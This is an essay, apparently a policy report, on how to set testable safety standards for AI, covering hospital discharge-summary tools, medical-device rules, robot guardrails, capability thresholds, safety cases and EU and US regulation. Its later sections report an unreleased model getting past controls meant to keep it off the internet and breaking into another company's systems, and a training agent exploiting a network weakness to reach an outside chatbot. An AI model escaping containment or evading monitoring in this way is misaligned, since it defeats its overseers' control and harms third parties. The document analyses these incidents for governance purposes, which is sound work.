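The MHRA warns that doctors may check less carefully once a product has proved reliable. A better model could then lead to more faulty summaries going out. If an update halves the number of faulty drafts to 100 but doctors relax and catch only half of them, 50 faulty summaries go out instead of 40. Workshop participants in the AI Airlock suggested monitoring how long doctors spend on a draft and how much they edit it. These are only indirect signs of how carefully doctors check, since a doctor may be quick because the draft is good.

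Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. A doctor who remembers giving a patient penicillin may question a statement that he is allergic to it. But if the text leaves out a pending biopsy result, nothing on the page reminds her of it.

### Testing the drafts, the doctors and both together

The hospital tests the drafts first. If 598 drafts contain no serious omissions, the hospital can be 95 percent confident, by the formula for failure-free tests, that the rate of serious omissions is below 1 in 200. A test that allows up to ten serious omissions is less likely to reject a good model but needs about 3,390 drafts.

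The narrow use gives the hospital a known set of cases to sample from, which the developer of an open-ended model lacks. The hospital has a list of every patient it discharged last year, so it can draw a random sample that follows the operational profile. It should count a patient admitted six times for the same illness only once, because the six records are much alike.

Marking the drafts is also feasible. If two doctors each spend 20 minutes comparing a draft with the full record, 598 drafts take about 400 hours. By comparison, marking tests for a thousand uses of the same model came to nearly 280 years of work.

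The hospital also needs a limit on statements that the record doesn't support and a limit on length, since a model that copied out the entire record would omit nothing.

The second test measures how often doctors catch serious omissions. The hospital plants one in each of 100 drafts, mixes these with sound drafts, and gives them to many different doctors. To show with 95 percent confidence that doctors catch more than 80 percent, they have to catch at least 87. Doctors whose true rate is 90 percent would pass about 88 percent of the time. Doctors may read more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, so the drafts should arrive at the normal pace on a normal shift. Someone should stop the faulty drafts before they reach a patient.

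The last test covers the finished product, and its 1-in-1,000 limit requires 2,995 approved summaries without a serious omission. This test matters most because it doesn't assume that the model and the doctors fail independently. If both overlook notes that another team typed, the first two tests could give good results while the approved summaries exceed the omission limit.

The model, the instructions, the summary's layout or the hospital's record system can later change. In *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (2026), Charlie Templeman-Coleman of NHS England describes an experiment with a summarising tool, run on synthetic records. His team asked whether a preapproved change plan could cover upgrading the tool's language model, for example from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4.6. They concluded that such plans can work alongside monitoring if they include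 sound ways to compare performance before and after a change.

A new model version is the hardest case for such a plan. It may be better on average but omit something the old version always included, so the plan should require repeating the full test with 598 drafts from new patients. Rewording a heading requires less testing. The hospital could run both layouts on the same old records and have doctors assess only the drafts that differ, though it has to allow for the model's wording varying between runs even when the layout is the same.

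### Whether instructions keep a model within its use

Telling a model what not to do is easier than building restrictions around it. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this approach in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025). They instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 to give only the kind of decision support that the US FDA does not regulate as a medical device. Both models followed the instruction on questions about preventive care, but in emergencies they often gave specific advice of the kind that would make a product a regulated device.

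Those models are now old, but newer evidence comes from TORTUS, a scribe in daily use that listens to consultations and uses a language model to write the clinical notes. It shouldn't add a diagnosis or treatment that nobody mentioned. In the AI Airlock, its maker checked real notes for content outside the product's purpose and found some in about 39 percent of notes without active safeguards and 20 percent with them.

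The maker reports much smaller numbers in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) because it counts chunks of text instead of whole notes.

| Test | Chunks outside the purpose, without the safeguard | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations | 2.2% | 0.3% | 86% |
| Real consultations | 2.9% | 1.3% | 55% |

The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 chunks and errors occur independently in each chunk. A requirement should use the larger, per-note figures, because doctors approve whole notes and never see the individual chunks.

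The safeguard in the table removes invented content after the model has written the note. The MHRA calls it consistently effective in both settings, which seems generous because it removed most of the invented content in simulation but only about half in real use.

A second safeguard checks what doctors type in the box for extra information and blocks instructions that conflict with the model's purpose. It worked in simulation, where testers entered many such instructions, but had no significant effect in real use, where doctors hardly ever do. Removing the box would have made the safeguard unnecessary, but doctors used the box in 15 percent of consultations, and their notes were more accurate when they did.

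After the safeguards, TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision on real consultations. If that means the consultation supports 98.9 percent of the statements in a note, a note with 20 statements has about a 20 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. Whether this is acceptable depends on which statements are unsupported, and a single score doesn't show whether the system invented an allergy or a hobby. TORTUS AI ran the tests and analysed the results itself, so an outside check would be welcome.

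The discharge product could also use ordinary software to compare every medicine named in the draft with the patient's record and block any that isn't there. This check would stop almost all invented medicines, whatever the model wrote, but it would not catch a wrong explanation of why a doctor stopped a real medicine.

### How medical regulators treat these products

In the US, the EU and the UK, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use. A narrow product can therefore be regulated as a medical device even if a general-purpose chatbot built on the same model is not.

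Whether an AI scribe counts as a medical device may differ between the US, the UK and the EU. In *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) answered "no" for the US, "probable" for the UK and "possible" for the EU. US law excludes several kinds of software from its definition of a device, including software for patient records, administrative support and some limited decision support for clinicians.

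HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports new MHRA guidance that clarifies the UK position on scribes. Under the guidance, a product that only transcribes, summarises conversations, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review is not a medical device. TORTUS and NHS England's discharge tool are nevertheless both on the market as Class I devices, the lowest UK risk class.

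Makers of Class I devices generally certify the products themselves. No outside body approved TORTUS or checks how its maker monitors it, so its status as a Class I device is not evidence of how often it goes wrong. A hospital that buys such a tool still needs the three tests.

Regulators are stricter with software that advises patients directly. Team Consulting's *Regulation by design* explains that the FDA treats software as a device by default if it gives patients recommendations. The chest-pain app from the earlier sections would count as a device under this default. In the EU, Ong and colleagues expect an application with a medical purpose to count as a device even though the status of the underlying model is unclear. If the application belongs to Class IIa or higher, it is also high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

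Regulating a language model as a medical device does not guarantee a demanding test either. Ong and colleagues point out that a model could get through the US 510(k) route by comparison with an existing device that contains no AI.

A narrow product can also become a medical device as its maker adds features. Numan, a digital healthcare provider in the AI Airlock, presents its language-model health coach as a wellness tool, but considered adding explanations of a user's own blood tests. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which does not represent the regulator's policy, reports that participants thought interpreting personal results in this way could turn the coach into a medical device. They thought that several harmless additions, such as a memory of past symptoms, clinicians' comments on test results, and advice for one condition, could together have the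 same effect. They also thought that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day might be a lifestyle tip for most people and medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

The participants preferred to judge a product by what it does, and didn't think a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was enough. Users can change what a product does just by asking it something new, as they can with the restaurant's ordering assistant.

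Under strict limits, a patient who finds the regulated app unhelpful can open a general-purpose chatbot that will answer anything, a drawback the workshop participants also discussed. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect people from bad answers, but unless the rule made an exception for emergencies, it would also stop a chatbot from telling the man with the tight chest to call an ambulance.

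### The UK National Commission's proposals

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its main proposal for new models is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe in practice, the regulator would authorise it more fully.

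This suits the discharge product well, because the supervised stage could double as its final test. The hospital discharges about 110 patients a day, so if a second doctor checked every approved summary against the record, it would have the 2,995 checked summaries it needs in about four weeks. At 20 minutes a summary, the checking would occupy about five doctors full time, which is expensive but would last only a month. The regulator would have to publish the limit beforehand, or the product could be treated as proved safe just because nobody complained.

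The commission also wants continuous monitoring for as long as a device is in use. This kind of monitoring works much better as a national system than as a duty on each hospital. Suppose the hospital goes on checking ten summaries a day, or 3,650 a year. It would find three or four serious omissions a year from a product exactly at its limit and about seven from one twice as bad, so it would struggle to tell them apart even after a year. Twenty hospitals that pooled their results would expect about 6 a month from the first product and 12 from the second, so they could notice the difference within a few months.

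HTN also lists recommendations that makers report on performance more regularly and disclose when it gets worse. Contracts would state which risk controls the maker provides and which the hospital provides, which are in effect assumptions of use. Some self-declared Class I products might need outside review before release. The commission also proposes fines for makers that break the rules and a public record of each device's safety incidents.

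The UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). The response sets priorities and first steps, so a hospital buying a discharge tool that autumn still had to design its own supervised stage.

### Vehicles and robots that run on foundation models

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes. In a car or robot, such a model may recognise objects, plan a task or control the motors directly. The product can have one testable function even when its surroundings, and sometimes the commands it receives, are not limited in advance. For example, a robot that fetches things has a clear function, but its owner can ask for anything in the house.

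Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, argue that such robots need safety layers separate from the model. They distinguish three kinds of safety:

- **Action safety** means staying within physical limits, such as not hitting anyone or overloading a joint.
- **Decision safety** means choosing sensible actions. A robot that gently places a soft toy on a hot stove respects every physical limit and still starts a fire.
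- **Human-centred safety** means behaving in ways that the people nearby can predict and trust.

In this design, one layer monitors the robot's perception, plans and movements for signs of danger. A second layer can intervene through two gates. The first rejects unsuitable plans and makes the robot plan again. The second, which the model cannot bypass, checks each movement and overrides any that would break a physical limit.

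Kim and colleagues consider training the model itself to be safe, as an alternative to using separate layers. They accept that training improves the model's usual behaviour. But if the trained model meets something new and chooses a dangerous movement, nothing stops the motors from carrying it out. Training data also contain few catastrophes, so the model learns least about the most important cases. Engineers can also test or replace a separate layer without retraining the model.

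Kim and colleagues' case is strongest for action safety. A gate that limits a robot's speed near people can be an ordinary monitor, simple enough to test against a numerical limit. The gate for plans is weaker, because judging whether a plan is sensible takes much of the broad understanding that the robot's own model needs. Designers often use another language model for this, and they acknowledge that it can invent things or be manipulated by a malicious prompt.

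Suppose a robot's model proposes something dangerous on 1 command in 1,000. Half of these proposals are collisions, and the movement gate stops 999 out of 1,000 of them. The other half are foolish plans, and the other gate stops 9 out of 10 of those. The robot then does something dangerous on about 1 command in 20,000. About 99 percent of these cases are foolish plans, so perfecting the movement gate would prevent only about 1 percent of them.

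Adding layers of checks also blocks more harmless commands. If each of three checks wrongly stops 2 percent of harmless commands, the robot refuses about 6 percent of them. Kim and colleagues suggest designing the layers together so that their margins of caution don't add up.

The case for judging the whole vehicle by its outcomes is that the public cares about crashes, so a regulator can limit those and leave the design to the maker, much as the US braking rule does. Counting outcomes also captures failures nobody listed and harm the safety layers cause, such as needless braking. And it lets a maker drop the separate layer if a single model drives better without one.

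The rate of a rare outcome takes a long time to measure. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash in 100 million miles and one crash with an injury in every million. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need six years without a fatal crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatal crash rate is no higher than that of human drivers. For injuries, about three weeks without such a crash would be enough. The maker would have to leave the software unchanged throughout the test, which is realistic for three weeks but not for six years. A low injury rate is some evidence that fatal crashes are rare too, but a car could avoid most small collisions and still mishandle the rare fast one.

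Outcome counting also means that the public shares the road with the car while the evidence is collected. That is a good reason to combine the two approaches for cars, by requiring tested layers for the worst physical hazards before release and then using crash counts to decide whether the whole car is good enough.

Performance standards fit a household robot less well than a self-driving car. Every car trip has the same function, to arrive without hurting anyone, and regulators can compare the results with human drivers. A robot may fold laundry in one home and hand tools to a child in another, so its "incidents per thousand commands" would depend on what people ask for, just as a chatbot's failure rate does. Its maker can still limit force and speed for every command. To set a limit on bad decisions, the maker would have to restrict the robot to one defined use, such as loading the dishwasher,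 as the hospital did.

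## Setting standards for a model whose uses stay open

Developers of general-purpose models rarely want to restrict them to one defined use, because customers pay for a model that can do almost anything. Regulators and developers have therefore turned to requirements that don't depend on an intended use. These requirements assume that a model can be dangerous before anyone knows what it will be used for, and researchers disagree about whether this is true.

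### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model. Their clearest example is a phishing email, which lures its reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link to click. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

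Suppose a model receives a million requests a day to write emails, and 100 of them come from phishers whose requests look like everybody else's. The model could refuse half of the phishing requests only by refusing about half a million honest ones as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons, since most of what an attacker would ask is ordinary biology. They want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners, and they think the company that hosts a model can catch misuse more easily by reviewing whole accounts than single requests. For example, suppose 1 user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each suspicious request doubles the odds that a user is one. One such request raises the chance to only 1 in 5,000, but ten raise it to about 1 in 11, and twenty to 99 percent. Nobody can review accounts this way when people download a model and run it on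 their own computers.

The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some outputs, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, are harmful however people use them. They also think it makes sense to study the model itself when the concern is that people rely too much on its legal or medical answers.

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Defenders of rules for models add that some dangerous abilities stay with the model wherever it is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use "upstream" safety for questions about such abilities, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Engineers traditionally assess "downstream"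 safety, which concerns a particular setting such as a road with a speed limit.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, gives an example of an upstream danger. OpenAI judged that its Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A company that puts Astra in a homework app gets a model with that ability, even if the app gives the model no way to use it.

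Some harm also involves no misuse. In July 2026, during an internal test of its hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model got past the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). No customer was using the model, so a rule that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many proposed rules ignore the realities of creating powerful AI safely, and the July break-in is an example of what such rules can miss.

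Even so, much of OpenAI's repair work went into strengthening the barriers between the model and the internet, not into changing the model itself. The risk depended on what the model could access as well as what it was able to do. A regulator can therefore require tests for dangerous abilities before anyone knows how a model will be used, but cannot conclude from those tests that the model is safe in every use.

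### Four kinds of requirement

Four kinds of requirement can apply to a model that is not intended for one specific use. The last column compares each with the six parts of a performance requirement: function, operating conditions, measure, limit, test method and statistical confidence.

| Requirement | What someone checks | Who usually checks | What counts as failure | Missing parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
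| Management duties | Named responsibilities, risk assessments and records | The developer, and a regulator where the law requires it | A missing or neglected step | All six |
| Disclosure of test results | Whether the report is complete and honest | Regulators, buyers and researchers | A missing or false report, but not a bad score | The limit, and often the operating conditions and confidence |
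| Capability thresholds | Whether the model has a dangerous ability and, if so, strong enough safeguards | Mostly the developer | Going ahead without the required safeguards | Usually a numerical limit and a stated confidence |
| Safety cases | Whether the evidence supports the claim that the risk is acceptable | The developer's reviewers, or a regulator in older industries | A gap in the argument that the developer cannot close | Any of the six, depending on the author |

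### Management duties and their record

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a typical set of management duties. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a legal analysis of the part on who manages risk inside a developer. The developer must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

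An inspector can check that somebody holds each responsibility and has a budget, but none of these duties limits how often the model may give a dangerous answer. Coglianese and Crum still favour this approach for models with many functions, because regulators don't know enough to set limits in advance. Critics object that a company can follow every step and still release an unsafe product.

Other industries provide some evidence. Fourteen US states passed laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without such laws. Releases fell by roughly 30 percent more where planning was compulsory, but she could detect the effect for only about six years. One plausible reason is that factories found the cheapest reductions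 when they made their first plans and had fewer left to find later.

California requires employers to have a programme for preventing workplace injuries. In 2012 a team led by John Mendeloff at RAND, a research institute, found that inspectors usually checked only whether a written programme existed. Penalising employers for a missing document had no clear effect on injuries. In about 5 percent of inspections, inspectors looked further and cited the employer for failing to train workers, deal with hazards or investigate accidents. Injury rates at those workplaces fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years.

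These studies suggest that management duties can reduce harm, but that their effect depends heavily on whether inspectors look beyond the paperwork. Researchers could tell whether the rules worked by counting injured workers and kilograms of chemicals. Nobody has a comparable count for the catastrophic risks of AI models, and a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the duties had prevented one.

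Regulators can also require companies both to manage risks and to meet a performance limit. A 1996 US rule required meat plants to plan for food-safety hazards and to meet limits on salmonella. Supreme Beef, a Texas beef grinder, failed three rounds of tests. In the first, 47 percent of samples contained salmonella, against a limit of 7.5 percent. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not shut the plant solely for failing the tests, because the bacteria might have arrived in the meat it bought. The tests revealed contamination that the plan had not prevented, but they couldn't show whether the plant or its suppliers were at fault. When a company builds a product on someone else's AI model and the product fails a test, it can be just as hard to tell which company is at fault.

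### Disclosure of test results

Disclosure rules require a developer to publish its findings and leave others to react. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a proposed US disclosure law, as a federal version of existing state laws, with requirements for published safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, and reports on the risks of models that companies use internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers the models that fall under California's law and those the EU classifies as having systemic risk.

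If a standard only requires developers to publish their test results, a developer could comply by reporting that its model tells half of all people with heart attacks to stay at home. The report would be useful to a company with a chest-pain app, which would then know not to buy the model. But it wouldn't help a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain without having read it.

Disclosure also gives developers a reason not to test too hard. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that builds a very effective attack with its own model may find a danger it cannot fix, and then has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous model. They want outsiders to lead these tests. A disclosure rule could reduce the problem by specifying the test method and the number of attempts. It would then be closer to a performance standard, but without a limit that the model must meet.

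### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold requires a developer to act when a model's test results reach it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. A model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level.

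This rule is stronger than disclosure because a bad result requires the developer to act. But the threshold and the standard for the safeguards are both described in words, so two honest teams could disagree about whether a risk is "sufficiently" small, much as two laboratories could disagree about whether an alarm sounds "promptly".

Testing for a dangerous ability also reverses the usual incentives. A manufacturer that prepares badly for a smoke alarm test hurts itself, but a weak test for a dangerous ability makes a model look safe, because the model stays below the threshold by failing the task. Suppose a model can complete a certain attack once in 200 attempts. If testers try it 50 times, they have a 78 percent chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 1,000 times has a 99 percent chance of at least one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below 1 in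 1,000, testers would need 2,995 attempts without a success, and each could take hours of computing. Even that result would apply only to the tools and instructions they used, and attackers may find better ones.

The developer usually decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Hashim objects in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that a private company is "grading its own homework", and thinks that no developer should decide whether its own model is safe enough to release.

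The board committee seems to have some power. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. But OpenAI can also change the thresholds, whereas a carmaker can't rewrite the braking standard when its cars approach the limit. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began preparing another version of its rules in August, when it also paused its largest planned training run of one kind. The new rules may well be better.

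### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable and support each step with evidence. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The approach suits unusual systems because the operator can choose evidence that fits its installation and the regulator can reject a weak argument.

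For an AI model, a safety case might claim that no user will get working instructions for a nerve agent. One branch would contain results from tests of the model's relevant knowledge, another would record how long specialists took to get around its safeguards, and a third would record how often monitoring catches people who do. Each branch can include a measurable requirement, but it is hard to show that the branches cover every way the harm could happen.

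A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it reassures people. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft type had a safety case, but a 2009 official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that it left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe, so they treated the case largely as paperwork.

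OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

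In November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which amounts to its own standard. According to 日本時事新聞, *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for ordinary work | Training the model to behave as intended, automatic filters and monitoring |
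| External deployment | The public and other companies use it | Training, filters and later investigation of suspicious users |

At OpenAI, a safety review assesses both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence isn't good enough, the company may stop training or withhold the model. This answers part of the objection to product rules, because it applies before there is a product. The protections also change with the setting. During research, the company relies on isolation because it can't yet count on the model's own behaviour. When staff use the model at work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation can no longer be the main protection.

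In the account, a central system must stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This is close to a full performance requirement because it has a function, a measure and a limit, and anyone with access could test it.

The 35-second limit begins with the order to halt, so it would not have covered most of the delay in a September incident. During training, an agent found a weakness in the network's address system and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. A better limit would run from when a model gets out until it stops. OpenAI has since made its system halt such jobs automatically, which should make such a limit achievable.

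For the model's own behaviour, the account describes tests of whether it evades restrictions and how easy it is to monitor, but the news report mentions no score that a model must reach before staff can use it. OpenAI chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and carries out the review. It has reason to take this work seriously after the July break-in, and it stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October to find the cause of the second incident. But an outsider could not use the published account to decide independently whether a model should have passed.

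### The EU's two tracks

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025; guide updated October 2026).

On the first track, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. It is high-risk if it is a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, or if its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assisting in robotic surgery.

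The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the duty closest to a performance standard. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and its instructions must state the level of accuracy and how the maker measured it. The intended purpose defines the system's function and at least some of its operating conditions, and the instructions give the measure. But "appropriate" needs a technical standard, or at least a well-argued choice by the maker, to turn it into a testable limit.

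The EU AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers of the most advanced models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report serious incidents. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires them to evaluate their models. These extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society.

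The second track therefore consists mostly of management duties and disclosure. The code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. The Commission has also started to use its powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

CERRE (2025), a research centre in Brussels, argues that AI agents fit neither of the two tracks neatly, because they work on their own across changing tasks. The same agent might book a flight and then rank job applicants. Only the second task is on the high-risk list, and the developer may not know that a customer has assigned it. CERRE proposes requiring companies to share more information after release, when such uses come to light.

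The tracks also started at different times. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties.

| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |

A tool that ranks job applicants will therefore have to comply about eight months before an AI system inside a medical device.

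### Who is responsible for a product built on another company's model

If a small company builds the chest-pain app on a large developer's model and sells it under its own name, the small company is the app's provider and so has to meet the high-risk duties. The developer keeps its separate duties for the model.

Responsibility can also pass to someone else after a sale. The European Commission's *Article 25* treats anyone as the provider of a high-risk system if they put their name on it, substantially modify it, or change its purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency that set a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it.

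The chatbot's original provider must then supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. It has none of these duties if it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the agency responsible for all its own duties without much of the information it needs to meet them.

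The chest-pain company is in a somewhat stronger position, because it bought a model as a part for its own system. The Act requires the company and the model's supplier to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. This rule doesn't contain the sentence that protects the chatbot's provider.

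These agreements resemble the assumptions of use that come with a processor, and they have the same weakness for language models. The developer can disclose that its model sometimes omits a medicine, but not which medicine it will omit or for which patient. A small company may also have little power to negotiate with a large supplier. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

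Adapting a general-purpose model doesn't usually change who is responsible for the model itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a model or fine-tunes it (trains it further on its own examples) becomes the provider of a new model only in exceptional cases. The company still has to meet the high-risk duties for the product it sells.

### The technical standards in December 2026

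Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing limits and test methods. These are European standards that the Commission has requested and accepted. If a product conforms to one, authorities presume that it meets the matching part of the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission checks each standard against the Act before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

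The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The European Parliament guide names this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if members had already supported it at the comment stage. They will address any comments from that stage in the next version. This gets standards out sooner, but manufacturers may have to design to a text that the two bodies already plan to correct.

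Only one harmonised standard has followed so far. EN 18286 is a quality management standard for organisations that supply AI systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026. The risk management standard went out for comment in May, according to CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, lists 35 AI documents under development, including a framework for trustworthy AI.

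The maker of the chest-pain app can thus already get official recognition for how it runs its company, but not for how it tests the app's accuracy. The accuracy standards may not contain numerical limits when they arrive. One limit could hardly suit both a surgical robot and a tool that sorts job applications, so the standards are more likely to set out how makers should choose and justify a limit.

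The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, calls on the Commission to make standards bodies' work on these standards more transparent. Companies that will have to follow a standard often help write it, so outsiders have good reason to want to know who asked for what.

The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points developers to the code of practice instead, but following the code doesn't give them the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

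### The US framework for access before release

In the US, an executive order of June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so developers are formally free to decline and release their models anyway.

In practice the government has more power than that. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as de facto licensing.

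Developers can read the duties the EU places on them before they train a model, although many of those duties set no limit. The US government has shown that it can stop a release within days, but The Information reported in November that the government was refusing to share information about the framework. The public therefore cannot tell what the testers measure, how many attempts they make, or what result would count as a failure, and a developer that fails has no published requirement to work towards. Thirty days is enough time to look for a few dangerous abilities, but far too short to measure how a model performs in thousands of uses.

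Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed test for weapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. The smoke alarm standard can specify the weight of its test hamburgers to the gram without that risk. But the government could keep only the test questions secret and publish the kinds of ability it tests for, the level at which it would object, and how confident it needs to be.

Some developers now ask for binding rules. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on capabilities, and supports a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Such a law could take the choice of threshold away from the developer, provided it specifies who sets the threshold, who runs the tests and who can halt a release.
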